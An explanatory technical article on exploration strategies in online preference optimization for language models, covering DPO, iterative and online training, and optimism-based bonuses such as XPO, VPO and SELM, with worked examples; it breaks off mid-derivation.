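# Exploration strategies in online preference optimization for language models

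## What is online preference optimization, and what counts as exploration in it?

Online preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses that the model itself produces during training. The model answers a prompt twice, a rater picks the better answer, and a training step makes answers like the preferred one more probable relative to answers like the other. The updated model then answers the next prompt. This is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the family of methods developers use to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. The rater can be a person, but researchers often use a reward model, which is a network that scores responses, or another language model, because human labels are expensive.

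Researchers treat the language model as a policy π, which assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. Raters can judge only the responses they are shown. If the policy concentrates early on a few kinds of answer, most comparisons will be between near-identical responses, and a better answer of another kind may never appear. Exploration refers to the ways of getting such answers compared. Researchers disagree about how much exploration online training needs beyond the randomness a language model already has.

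To illustrate the definitions with simple arithmetic, suppose a model can give only two responses to the prompt "Explain to a ten-year-old why the Moon changes shape." Response A is a correct paragraph about sunlight and the Moon's orbit. Response B tells the child to hold a ball in front of a lamp in a dark room, turn around slowly, and watch the bright part grow and shrink. Raters tend to like B better, but the model gives A 99 times in 100.

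### From a comparison to a training loss

The rater's label is a single bit: B beat A, or A beat B. Developers ask for comparisons because people struggle to give accurate absolute scores and find it easier to choose between two options, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, explain. The choice is still noisy, since another rater might well have picked A. The standard treatment of this noise is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y) and that only the difference between two rewards matters:

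P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If B has reward 2 and A has reward 1, B wins with probability σ(1), about 73 percent. Rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same probability, so comparisons can determine the rewards for a prompt only up to an added constant. The model also puts all responses on one scale, so it can't represent cyclic preferences, where A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. Dong and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation that may miss some of the complexity of human preference.

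Maximizing the reward alone would be a mistake. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a reward for safety, which a model can maximize by never answering anything. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model, the reference model π_ref, which is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning on example answers:

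J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

The expectation E runs over prompts and over responses from π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts probability on responses that π_ref seldom gives. The number β sets the price of such departures. This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

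where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

In the Moon example, the best policy depends heavily on β, even when the rewards stay the same. The reference model gives the lamp-and-ball answer 1 percent of the time. The best policy gives it 2.7 percent of the time with β = 1, 6.9 percent with β = 0.5, and 99.6 percent with β = 0.1. Exploration matters most when β is small, because the best policy can then consist almost entirely of responses that the starting model rarely gives.

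Nobody can compute Z(x) for real text, because it is a sum over every possible response. Earlier RLHF systems worked around this in two stages: they fitted a reward model to the comparisons and then improved the policy against it with a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO). Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removes the separate reward model. It starts by solving the equation above for the reward:

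r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Now substitute this into the Bradley–Terry formula. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two β log Z(x) terms cancel, and the probability of the observed label depends only on quantities that a language model can compute. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, with y_w for the response the rater preferred and y_l for the other:

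L = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) ).

The quantity β log(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward, so one network serves as both policy and reward model. Each gradient step raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to that of the other, though the preferred response can still become less probable if the other's log-probability falls more. The step is larger when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly. If A and B are compared many times and 73 percent of the labels favor B, the loss is lowest when B's implicit reward exceeds A's by 1. At β = 0.1, the policy with this difference is the one that gives B 99.6 percent of the time. DPO can reach this policy only if the data contain pairs with both an A and a B.

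### Offline, iterative and online training

DPO in its original form is offline. Developers collect all the labelled pairs before training starts, often from other models. During training, the policy moves away from the labelled responses, sometimes very far. Dong and colleagues cite a 2022 Anthropic measurement in which the average ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the initial one exceeded e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

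Online training closes the gap with a loop:

1. Sample: draw a prompt, and draw two responses to it from the current policy.
2. Label: have the rater choose one.
3. Update: change the policy with the DPO loss on the new pair, or on all pairs so far.
4. Repeat with the updated policy.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran this loop with a large language model as the rater in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. The method is now commonly known as online DPO. They drew fresh responses at every training step, in batches of 128, and treated both responses and labels as fixed when computing the gradient. Their policy was an extra-small version of Google's PaLM 2, and their rater was a large version of the same model. The rater's choices matched human choices about 70 percent of the time.

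Iterative DPO runs the same loop in a few large rounds. The policy answers thousands of prompts, the rater labels them all, and training then makes many updates before the next round of sampling. This is easier to organize and suits human raters. Xiong and colleagues note that Anthropic and Meta had refreshed their models and collected new human comparisons roughly once a week. However, late in a round, the policy is learning from the answers of an earlier version of itself.

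Guo and colleagues distinguish on-policy training, in which the responses come from the policy being trained, from online training, in which the feedback on those responses also arrives during training. They said online methods could also use responses from other sources, but that this was rare at the time. Several exploration methods now do this deliberately.

In early 2024, Guo and colleagues compared online and offline DPO on a summarization task. Human judges preferred the online model in 64 percent of comparisons and the offline model in 8 percent, with ties in the rest. Offline DPO also deteriorated sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online version kept improving. However, the offline model learned from human labels and the online model from the labels of a much larger language model, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of fresh feedback.

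Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) separate these causes more carefully in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. They gave offline and iterative DPO the same initial dataset, with a "golden" reward model standing in for the true preferences. In the iterative version, a separate preference model was trained on that dataset and then labelled the policy's fresh responses. Iterative DPO performed better at both policy sizes tested (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters), even though the preference model's labels could not add information about the golden preferences, since it was trained only on comparisons that offline DPO also used. Zhang and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the gap to the separate model, which captured the preferences more accurately than the policy's implicit reward did, though they accept that training on the policy's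 own responses probably helps too. Their offline method, which trains the policy on the separate model's estimated probabilities, performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42 percent less training time. An advantage for online training is therefore weak evidence that fresh comparisons were informative, particularly when they were labelled by a frozen model trained on the old data.

### Passive and deliberate exploration

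In plain online DPO, variety comes only from random sampling. Two responses drawn from the policy usually differ, and occasionally one is unusual. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) calls this passive exploration. In the Moon example, a pair contains one answer of each kind with probability 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about one time in fifty. Nearly all the other pairs contain two A answers and give no information about the lamp and the ball.

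A one-in-fifty chance of sampling B may be enough, because a training run covers many thousands of prompts and what a model learns about hands-on explanations from one prompt can carry over to others. But if the chance is one in a million, passive sampling will in practice never find B. Xie and colleagues proved that in bad cases the number of comparisons online DPO needs grows exponentially in 1/β. The uses they had in mind included generating novel proofs. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, so a model that proposed sufficiently novel proofs could in principle learn from raters who could not have written them, but it is unlikely to find such proofs by chance.

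Deliberate exploration means changing the loss, the sampler or the choice of pairs so that responses with more epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data would remove, get compared. For example, a few dozen labels could settle whether response B beats response A 73 percent of the time or 30 percent. If the true rate is 73 percent, more labels won't raise it to 100, because the remaining variation is noise.

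The most common principle for deliberate exploration is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable view of the rewards that is consistent with the data. Suppose the rater has never seen response B, so the labels so far are consistent with B being either excellent or poor. An optimistic learner assumes B is excellent and tries it. The learner then either finds a better answer or learns from the label that B is poor and stops wasting samples on it. The comparison is useful in both cases, which may not be true for an unusual response picked at random.

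The idea comes from the study of bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only that option's payoff. The classical optimistic rule, which dates to Lai and Robbins in 1985, computes a confidence interval for each option's payoff and picks the option whose interval has the highest upper end. In dueling bandits, developed from the late 2000s, the learner instead picks two options and observes which one wins. Online preference optimization is a dueling bandit problem in which the options are the possible responses to a prompt, and their number is astronomical.

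That number is hard to obtain because nobody knows how to compute trustworthy confidence intervals for the rewards of all possible texts under a large neural network. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a key reason why the preference methods of the time left out optimism. The paper also points out that offline training calls for pessimism instead. Since no further label can correct a mistake, it is safer to steer the policy away from responses whose reward is uncertain.

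### Where exploration can enter

One way to explore is through the loss, by adding a bonus to the DPO objective that favours policies under which uncertain responses might turn out to be good. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, write the common pattern as the DPO objective plus α·G(π), where G is the bonus and α its weight. The bonus affects which responses the rater sees only indirectly, by changing the policy that generates the next samples.

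Three groups proposed bonuses of this kind in May 2024: Mei and colleagues (VPO), Xie and colleagues (XPO), and Zhang, Yu and colleagues (SELM). *Self-Exploring Language Models*, the SELM paper, explains the intuition with two reward functions that fit the existing labels equally well, one of which has a higher peak in an unexplored region. Ordinary fitting does not favour either, but the bonus selects the one with the higher peak. All three methods avoid explicit confidence intervals, which made optimism practical for language models. They are the baseline for later work, some of it critical. Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that bonuses built in this way can fail to favour rare responses at all.

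Exploration can also come from the sampler, the distribution from which the two responses are drawn, and the responses can come from different policies. In the scheme that Xiong and colleagues analysed in 2023, a "main agent" gives the best answer it can based on current knowledge, while an "enhancer" gives an answer that makes the comparison as uncertain as possible, within a limit on how much it can differ from the main agent. The enhancer's answers can be bad because only the main agent has to end up good. XPO changes both the loss and the sampler, taking one response from the current policy and the other from the reference model.

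The remaining place for exploration is the choice of pairs. The policy generates several candidates for each prompt, and the learner chooses two to compare. In the version of iterative DPO that Zhang and colleagues describe, the preference model picks the best and worst of K candidates, which is the pair whose outcome it already predicts with the most confidence. This gives the policy a clear contrast to learn from, but it doesn't reduce uncertainty about the reward, so it isn't exploration. To explore, the learner would choose a pair whose outcome is hard to predict for lack of data, which requires an estimate of its own uncertainty, such as the disagreement among several reward models. The informative answers also have to be among the candidates. If the policy gives B once in a hundred tries, a set of eight answers to the Moon prompt will contain B less than 8 percent of the time.

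## Why can feedback become less informative as the policy sharpens?

Two things can go wrong when a policy concentrates on a few kinds of response. The rater may compare answers that are nearly the same, so each label provides little information. Or the policy may never produce the best answer, so no label can favour it. Either problem can occur without the other. A policy that splits its answers evenly between two mediocre explanations gets informative comparisons but can still miss a much better third one. Once a policy has settled on the best answer, nearly all its comparisons are between duplicates, but this does no harm because there is no better answer to find.

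### Near-identical pairs

Suppose a policy has only two possible responses, one of them with probability p. Two independent samples differ with probability 2p(1 − p).

| Probabilities of the two responses | Chance that two samples differ | Pairs sampled per useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.095 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.0198 | 50.5 |

If the rater labels every pair, getting a useful comparison takes about 25 times as many labels when the policy favors one answer 99 to 1 as it does at even odds. Developers can discard exact duplicates before paying for labels, but long responses rarely match word for word. Labels are wasted on pairs that differ in wording but agree in substance. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to classify the sentiment of a remark about water-rich foods.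 One pair of sampled answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."; another was "positive" and "Neutral." Only a choice between the answers in the second pair provides information about which sentiment is correct.

DPO learns little from duplicates for a mechanical reason. On a single pair, the gradient of the loss is

−β · (1 − σ(r̂)) · [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)],

where r̂ is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the other, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. If the two responses are the same, the terms in square brackets cancel and the weights don't move. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, extend the argument to paraphrases. They show, under some assumptions about the network, that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the network's internal representations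 of the two responses. The constant can differ from pair to pair, so the theorem is a reason to expect small updates from paraphrases and does not guarantee them.

### Lopsided pairs

Comparing responses that differ in substance can also be uninformative if the rater's choice is nearly certain. When the reward gap is Δ, the better response wins with probability σ(Δ). Fisher information measures how precisely data determine an unknown number. One label provides σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) of Fisher information about Δ, which falls from 0.25 at a gap of 0 to 0.105 at a gap of 2 and 0.018 at a gap of 4.

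After n labels, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1/√(n × information). Reducing it to 0.5 takes about 16 labels if the true gap is 0, 38 if it is 2, and 227 if it is 4. At a gap of 4, the better response wins 98 percent of the time, so nearly every label is the same. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares this to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how strong either player is.

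By this formula alone, the ideal comparison would be an answer against itself, since the gap is then exactly 0. But the learner knows that gap in advance. A label is useful if it improves predictions about other responses as well. Shen and colleagues capture this by describing each response with a vector of features φ, such as the last layer of a reward network produces, and treating the reward as a weighted sum of those features. The information that one comparison gives about the weights is

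(φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ · p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that response 1 wins. This is large only if the responses have different features and the outcome is uncertain.

Suppose the reward for an explanation of the Moon's phases is w times how hands-on it is, and the true w is 1. If two answers differ by d in how hands-on they are, one label carries d²σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) of information about w. That comes to 0.0025 at d = 0.1 and 0.20 at d = 1. It peaks at 0.44 near d = 2.4, where the answers differ a good deal but the worse one still wins about 8 percent of the time, and drops to 0.02 by d = 8.

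Shen and colleagues tested the idea on three language models, with existing reward models as raters. A new reward model trained more efficiently on sets of pairs chosen by the combined measure than on either the pairs with the most even predicted odds or those with the largest predicted gap.

Sampling far from the policy's mode can also waste labels. If the sampler produces garbled text, the rater will reject it almost every time. A few such labels help the model learn that these answers are bad, but further ones add almost nothing.

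### A best response that never comes up

In the Moon example with β = 0.1, the best policy gives the lamp-and-ball answer 99.6 percent of the time, and only about one pair in 110 contains both kinds of answer. This does no harm here because the policy has sharpened on the right answer, but it is a problem when a policy is sharp from the start and favours the wrong one.

Such a case lies behind the exponential growth in comparisons that Xie and colleagues proved for online DPO. Their Proposition 2.1 rests on an example with one prompt and two responses, *a* with reward 1 and *b* with reward ½. The reference model gives *a* with probability ε = exp(−1/(8β)). The learner has only two policies to choose from: the reference model, and the best policy, which gives *a* almost every time. Training starts from the reference model and goes as follows:

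1. The policy produces two responses. Both are *b* with probability (1 − ε)², which is at least 1 − 2ε.
2. The rater compares *b* with *b*. The implicit rewards cancel, so the DPO loss on this pair is −log σ(0) = log 2 under either policy.
3. Since both policies fit the data equally well, DPO may keep the reference model.
4. The next round begins exactly where this one did.

The chance that this continues for 1/(2ε) rounds is about 1/e, or 37 percent. Substituting for ε gives the proposition. For any β below (log 2)/8 (about 0.087), there is a reference model with which online DPO, making one comparison per round, can stay at least 1/8 short of the best achievable objective for up to ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds. At β = 0.03, the reference model gives the better response about once in 65 tries, and the bound is about 32 rounds. At β = 0.01, it does so about once in 268,000 tries, and the bound is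 about 134,000 rounds.

The shortfall of 1/8 comes from comparing the two policies on the penalized objective. A policy that always answers *a* receives a reward of 1 and incurs a penalty of β log(1/ε), which equals 1/8 in this construction, so it scores 0.875. The reference model has no penalty but scores only slightly more than 0.5. For small β the actual shortfall is therefore close to 3/8, and 1/8 is a conservative lower bound.

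On-policy sampling does not help here because the current policy is still the reference model, so *a* is as rare among the fresh responses as it was among the old ones. More labels comparing *b* with *b* do not change the policy, however accurate the rater is. Xie and colleagues distinguish this problem from the more familiar complaint that offline DPO lacks on-policy data. In their example, offline DPO, iterative DPO and RLHF with PPO all fail because the reference model gives poor coverage of the best response. Even when *a* is compared with *b*, it wins only 62 percent of the time.

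The proposition describes a worst case, and β affects the waiting time less directly than the formula suggests. The waiting time depends on ε, and the construction makes ε smaller as β falls. If a reference model gives the better answer 1 percent of the time, about one pair in fifty will contain both answers at the start of training, whatever β is. A small β makes very rare responses worth pursuing, because raising a response from probability ε to near certainty incurs a KL penalty of β log(1/ε). At β = 0.01, the penalty for even a one-in-a-million answer is only about 0.14 in reward.

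The scale of the rewards also matters, because the need for exploration depends on the size of β relative to the differences in reward. Xie and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their experiments, just above the proposition's range, where the formula gives fewer than two rounds. But if the two rewards were 10 and 5 instead of 1 and ½, the same construction at β = 0.1 would give 134,000 rounds, as it did before at β = 0.01.

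The example also excludes two ways that DPO could avoid getting stuck. It has only one prompt, so the network can't learn something from other prompts that makes *a* more likely, as it might in a real training run. And in the proof, DPO can keep the reference model when the two policies tie. Breaking the tie in favour of the untested policy would solve the problem immediately, and an exploration bonus in the loss is meant to favour untested policies in roughly this way.

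### How much variety does training remove?

The objective itself causes some sharpening. Its optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds between two responses by exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.1, a difference of 1 changes the odds by a factor of about 22,000. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that two equally good responses keep their original odds. A correct solution that the reference model rarely gives therefore stays rare relative to an equally correct common one, and DPO does not restore variety lost earlier.

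That earlier loss can be large. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows two series of models, Think and Instruct, from a base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. One of its diversity measures uses sentence embeddings to compare the meanings of sampled answers. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning removed an average of 62 percent of the base model's diversity in the Think series and 38 percent in the Instruct series across 15 tasks. DPO then reduced diversity more in the Instruct series, which had more left. On three mathematics and coding tasks, DPO slightly increased the Think model's diversity.

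The paper links the heavy early loss in the Think series to its training answers, which came from only two teacher models. If fine-tuning has already made a good kind of answer very rare, the ε in Xie and colleagues' example is very small when preference training starts. However, the largest losses were on easier tasks with one dominant solution method, and a policy may give up little by always using that method.

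*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measures variety in wording separately from variety in whole answers, across successive training stages of the open chat model Zephyr. On 200 questions, DPO reduced the average entropy per token, the model's uncertainty about each next piece of text, by 34 percent, from 1.175 to 0.776. Even the lower figure leaves a huge number of possible wordings for a long answer. The share of questions on which all the sampled answers fell into a single cluster rose from 0 to 4 percent. The paper calls this a collapse, but the model still gave more than one kind of answer on the other 96 percent of questions. In reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which uses no preference labels, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy and response diversity fell together.

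*DIVE* (2025), a paper on iterative self-improvement, argues that the loss of diversity accumulates as sampling, labelling and training repeat, because each round samples from a policy that the previous round has narrowed. Comparing models before and after one stage of DPO would not show this effect.

### Do labels teach less from round to round?

Few studies measure how much a model learns from each label as online training continues. Most published measurements are of related quantities, such as how similar the paired responses are or how strongly raters prefer one of them.

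The most direct figures on similarity between chosen and rejected responses come from Wang and colleagues, who studied self-rewarding training. In this method, a model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them itself, and is trained with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring response (chosen) to the lowest-scoring one (rejected). The researchers ran four rounds with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, score the chosen and rejected responses. The gap between their scores shrank about ninefold, and their internal representations became more alike.

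Wang and colleagues describe this as a vanishing learning signal that makes training collapse, but their own results are milder. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the model's win rate against a version of GPT-4 rose from 11.0 percent after the first round to 15.7, 17.1 and 19.7 percent after the next three, though it improved more slowly in the fourth round than at first. On another benchmark, Arena-Hard, its score fell from 9.4 to 8.8 in that round. The gap may also have shrunk because the model rated its own answers and became less accurate at choosing the best and worst as they improved.

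When Wang and colleagues took the rejected answer from the initial model whenever its worst attempt scored lower, the win rate after four rounds reached 29.1 percent. The result of comparing a good answer with an early bad one is fairly predictable, so the benefit probably came more from giving the policy a clearer contrast to learn from than from new information about the reward. Pairs also became more similar in the narrower setting of *From Generic Empathy to Personalized Emotional Support* (2025), where the correlation between chosen and rejected responses rose across rounds of preference training.

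The largest record of this kind from human raters is older and comes from Meta's training of the chat version of Llama 2. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, sampling from better models as they became available. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the share of pairs rated "negligibly better or unsure" rose dramatically, while the share rated "significantly better" fell. The paper attributes this to raters increasingly seeing two equally good answers, though Meta also hired more raters and collected more multi-turn conversations over the same period. Whether the later labels were less informative depends on why the answers were rated so close. Comparing two good answers can be very informative if they take different approaches, but not if they are paraphrases of each other, and the ratings don't distinguish these cases.

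Feedback may also become less informative because raters change, even when the responses do not. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. They kept only pairs of models that stayed the same from May 2023 to August 2024, and found that raters grew harsher. The share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, at the expense of votes for a winner, and the rise also appeared when they followed the same voters over time. The share of ties did not change, which suggests that raters were not simply becoming more indecisive. A developer who discards "both are bad" votes would get fewer usable preferences over time, even from models that never change. The comparison with Llama 2 is loose because Arena visitors write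 their own prompts and Meta's raters were paid.

Developers can also offset the trend by changing the prompts. Meta ran six rounds of preference collection for Llama 3 and made the prompts more complex as the model improved (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). A policy that gives one kind of answer to easy questions may still give varied answers to hard ones. These changes make it difficult to identify a trend in label quality from production records, because developers are counteracting the trend while they collect the data.

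The best evidence that labels can stay informative comes from another Meta project, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers 15 versions of a model for chatting with fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Human annotators supplied the preferences, and the team retrained its reward model as each batch arrived. The table gives the share of preferences that the reward model predicted correctly on three successive batches drawn from existing conversations.

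| Batch (2024) | Before training on the batch | After training on the batch |
|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% | 72.1% |
| November | 55.7% | 72.5% |
| December | 61.9% | 74.2% |

The reward model's accuracy after training rose slightly. If the annotators had been choosing between increasingly similar responses, their choices should have become harder to predict, and this accuracy should have moved towards 50 percent. The low accuracy before training indicates that each batch contained preferences the model had not learned from earlier labels. Contradictory labels are unlikely to explain that low accuracy, since later reward models did as well on the old batches as earlier ones had.

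However, Nie and colleagues drew alternative responses from a pool of models or had a model rewrite a response according to expert instructions, rather than sampling pairs from a single sharpening policy. They also filtered out pairs that differed too much in superficial features such as length. Their results therefore show that feedback can remain useful over several months when developers supply the variety themselves, but not what would have happened with ordinary sampling.

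A separate experiment by the same team shows why this question is hard to settle. Three annotators judged each pair, and the team compared a newly trained reward model with an untrained baseline. Training raised accuracy from 59.0 to only 60.2 percent when measured against one randomly chosen annotator's label per pair, but from 66.8 to 71.0 percent on the pairs where all three annotators agreed. Most of the improvement did not show up with one noisy label per pair. A study that tracked information per label over many rounds would probably need several raters for each test pair, which may be one reason such studies are rare.

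## How does an exploration bonus in the DPO loss work?

SELM, VPO and XPO, all from May 2024, each add a term to the DPO loss. Training still fits the preference labels, but it also lowers the log-probability of familiar responses, such as those the reference model usually gives. This could produce gibberish rather than informative comparisons, but the term is justified as a form of optimism because it equals, up to sign, scale and a constant, the best score that any policy could reach under the fitted rewards.

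### Fitting the rewards optimistically

Ordinary reward fitting looks for the reward function r that minimizes

ℓ(r) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

summed over all labelled pairs. Many reward functions can fit about equally well, and an optimistic learner picks the one that promises the most. In the simplest version, with which Zhang and colleagues introduce SELM, that is the one whose best response has the highest reward. All three methods refine this by including the usual penalty for departing from the reference model. They measure the promise of a reward function by its value, the score of the best policy under it:

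J*(r) = max over π of { E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) }.

The optimistic learner then minimizes ℓ(r) − α·J*(r). A larger α allows a worse fit to the labels in exchange for a higher value. Mei and colleagues trace the approach to Kumar and Becker's 1982 work on adaptive control.

The value looks expensive to compute, because it depends on the best policy for r, and every small change to r would call for a new round of policy training. The equation behind DPO removes this difficulty. If π is the best policy for r, then

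r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) = β log Z(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. The policy's score is the average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over its own responses. By the equation above, that difference is c(x) whichever response the policy gives. Therefore

J*(r) = E[c(x)],

with the average taken over prompts.

### Fixing the offset

The offset c(x) is exactly the part of the reward that comparisons cannot determine. A learner could add 1,000 to every reward, fit the labels just as well, and raise J* by 1,000. Without a further restriction, an optimistic learner would keep increasing the offset indefinitely, which would not favour any response over another.

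VPO solves this with a calibration condition. Mei and colleagues require the reward to average zero over the responses of some fixed "calibration" policy π_cal:

E[r(x, y)] = 0 for y drawn from π_cal.

Substituting the expression for r gives

E[c(x)] = −β·E[log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] for y drawn from π_cal.

The left side is the value, so the value now depends on the policy's probabilities, which a language model can compute. (Two intermediate lines of the published derivation omit the factor β in front of log Z, but the final formula is correct.) The reference model's log-probability does not change during training, so it can be dropped. The VPO loss for online training is then

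Σ (DPO loss on each pair) + αβ·E[log π(y|x)] for y drawn from π_cal.

The condition does not restrict which policies VPO can learn, because every policy satisfies it for some choice of c(x). Mei and colleagues point out that replacing zero with any other constant leads to the same algorithm.

SELM reaches the same result differently. Zhang and colleagues subtract the average reward of the reference model's responses from the value, instead of fixing the average reward. An offset in the reward raises both quantities equally, so it cancels. This leaves −β·E[log(π/π_ref)] over the reference model's responses, which is VPO's bonus with the reference model as π_cal.

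### Why avoiding familiar responses is optimistic

Every policy is the best policy for some reward function. If familiar responses have an average reward of zero, a policy that mostly avoids them can be best only if other responses have rewards high enough to outweigh the KL penalty it incurs. Lowering the probability of familiar responses therefore amounts to assuming that other responses have much higher rewards. With π_cal = π_ref, the best policy's value is β·KL(π_ref‖π), which measures how far it would beat the reference model. This divergence is the reverse of the one in the usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref).

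In the Moon example, now suppose the reference model gives the paragraph about sunlight (A) 90 percent of the time and the lamp-and-ball answer (B) 10 percent of the time. The expected bonus term is 0.9·log π(A) + 0.1·log π(B), and training pushes it down. The table shows this term for four policies, along with the rewards that would make each one optimal when β = 1.

| Probability of A / B | Expected log-probability | Value J* | Reward of A | Reward of B |
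|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 / 0.01 | −0.47 | 0.14 | 0.24 | −2.16 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 (reference) | −0.325 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.37 | −0.22 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 / 0.9 | −2.08 | 1.76 | −0.44 | 3.96 |

The term is highest at the reference model and falls as the policy moves away in either direction, so the bonus also rewards a policy that makes the rare answer even rarer. In the first row, B is a terrible answer, and the best policy beats the reference model by dropping it, but the gain is small because the reference model gives B only a tenth of the time. If B is excellent, as in the last row, switching to it gains far more, so the bonus favours moving towards B most strongly.

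Zhang and colleagues rewrite the gradient of the bonus as an average over the current policy's responses. It pushes each response down with weight π_ref(y|x)/π(y|x). At the 0.5/0.5 policy, the weight is 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so A loses probability and B gains it. At the reference model, all the weights are 1 and the pushes cancel on average, so the first steps away from it depend on the labels and on which responses happen to be sampled.

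Zhang and colleagues also argue that SELM's bonus is more selective than DPO alone. They note that DPO already moves probability away from the reference model's responses, which they describe as favouring unseen responses indiscriminately, whereas the bonus suppresses responses with a low implicit reward. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a low implicit reward only means that the policy gives the response less often than the reference model does. The bonus adds no independent information about which responses are bad.

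Where the freed probability goes depends on what the network has learned from earlier labels and its original training, not on the bonus. There are millions of unfamiliar responses, most of them useless. If raters have consistently preferred concrete explanations, for example, an unfamiliar concrete explanation is likely to gain more than garbled text.

### The XPO algorithm, line by line

In XPO, the bonus works together with a change in sampling. The algorithm in Xie and colleagues takes a number of rounds T, the penalty weight β and the bonus weight α, and runs as follows:

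1. Set the first policy π₁ equal to the reference model and start with an empty dataset.
2. In round t, draw a prompt. Draw one response y from the current policy π_t and another, ỹ, from the reference model.
3. Have the rater choose between y and ỹ, and add the labelled pair to the dataset.
4. Find the policy that minimizes α·Σ log π(ỹ) + Σ (DPO loss), where the first sum runs over all the reference responses so far and the second over all the labelled pairs. This becomes π_{t+1}.
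5. After T rounds, return whichever of the policies scores best on the penalized objective, which a developer can estimate on validation data.

With α = 0, this is online DPO except that one of the two responses comes from the reference model. Each reference response appears in both the DPO loss and the bonus. The bonus lowers its probability regardless of the label, while the DPO loss raises its probability relative to the other response if the reference response wins the comparison.

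Drawing one response from a fixed source matters because the bonus can favour a worse response. Suppose it has moved nearly all the probability to B, but B is worse than A. If both responses came from the current policy, almost every pair would compare B with B. Labels on those pairs could not correct the mistake, and the bonus would keep favouring B. When the reference model supplies the second response, about 90 percent of the pairs compare B with A, and the rater soon corrects the error. Xie and colleagues warn that sampling both responses from the current policy can fail in this way when β is small, even if the reference model covers the good responses well. Their analysis also allows the second response to come from any other fixed policy, or from a random choice among all the policies so far.

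Xie and colleagues derive the bonus by treating each token as a separate decision. Adding a given token to a text always produces the same longer text, so the only randomness in a response comes from the model's own choices. The equation r = β log(π/π_ref) + c(x) therefore holds for every complete response when π is the best policy, and any response can be used to estimate the value. XPO uses responses ỹ from the reference model. The true reward of such a response does not depend on the policy, so training can raise the estimated value only by lowering log π(ỹ). The derivation would not apply to a task where outside random events affect what happens between the model's choices.

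Earlier methods with this kind of optimism generally required solving constrained problems that gradient descent could not handle. XPO's loss is differentiable, and Xie and colleagues describe it as a one-line change to existing code. The loss is still non-convex, so gradient descent can stop at a solution that isn't the best one. As the table above shows, the bonus term peaks at the reference model and slopes down on both sides, so a policy can settle on the wrong side. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to become harder as β shrinks, which is where exploration is most needed. Their guarantee assumes that each round finds the true minimum.

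### How labels outweigh the bonus

The bonus is useful only if the policy gives up on an unfamiliar response that turns out to be bad. For the two-answer example, one can calculate when this happens. Suppose the rater has compared A with B N times and B won a share w of those comparisons. Using the VPO loss with π_cal = π_ref, and writing p for the policy's probability of B, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

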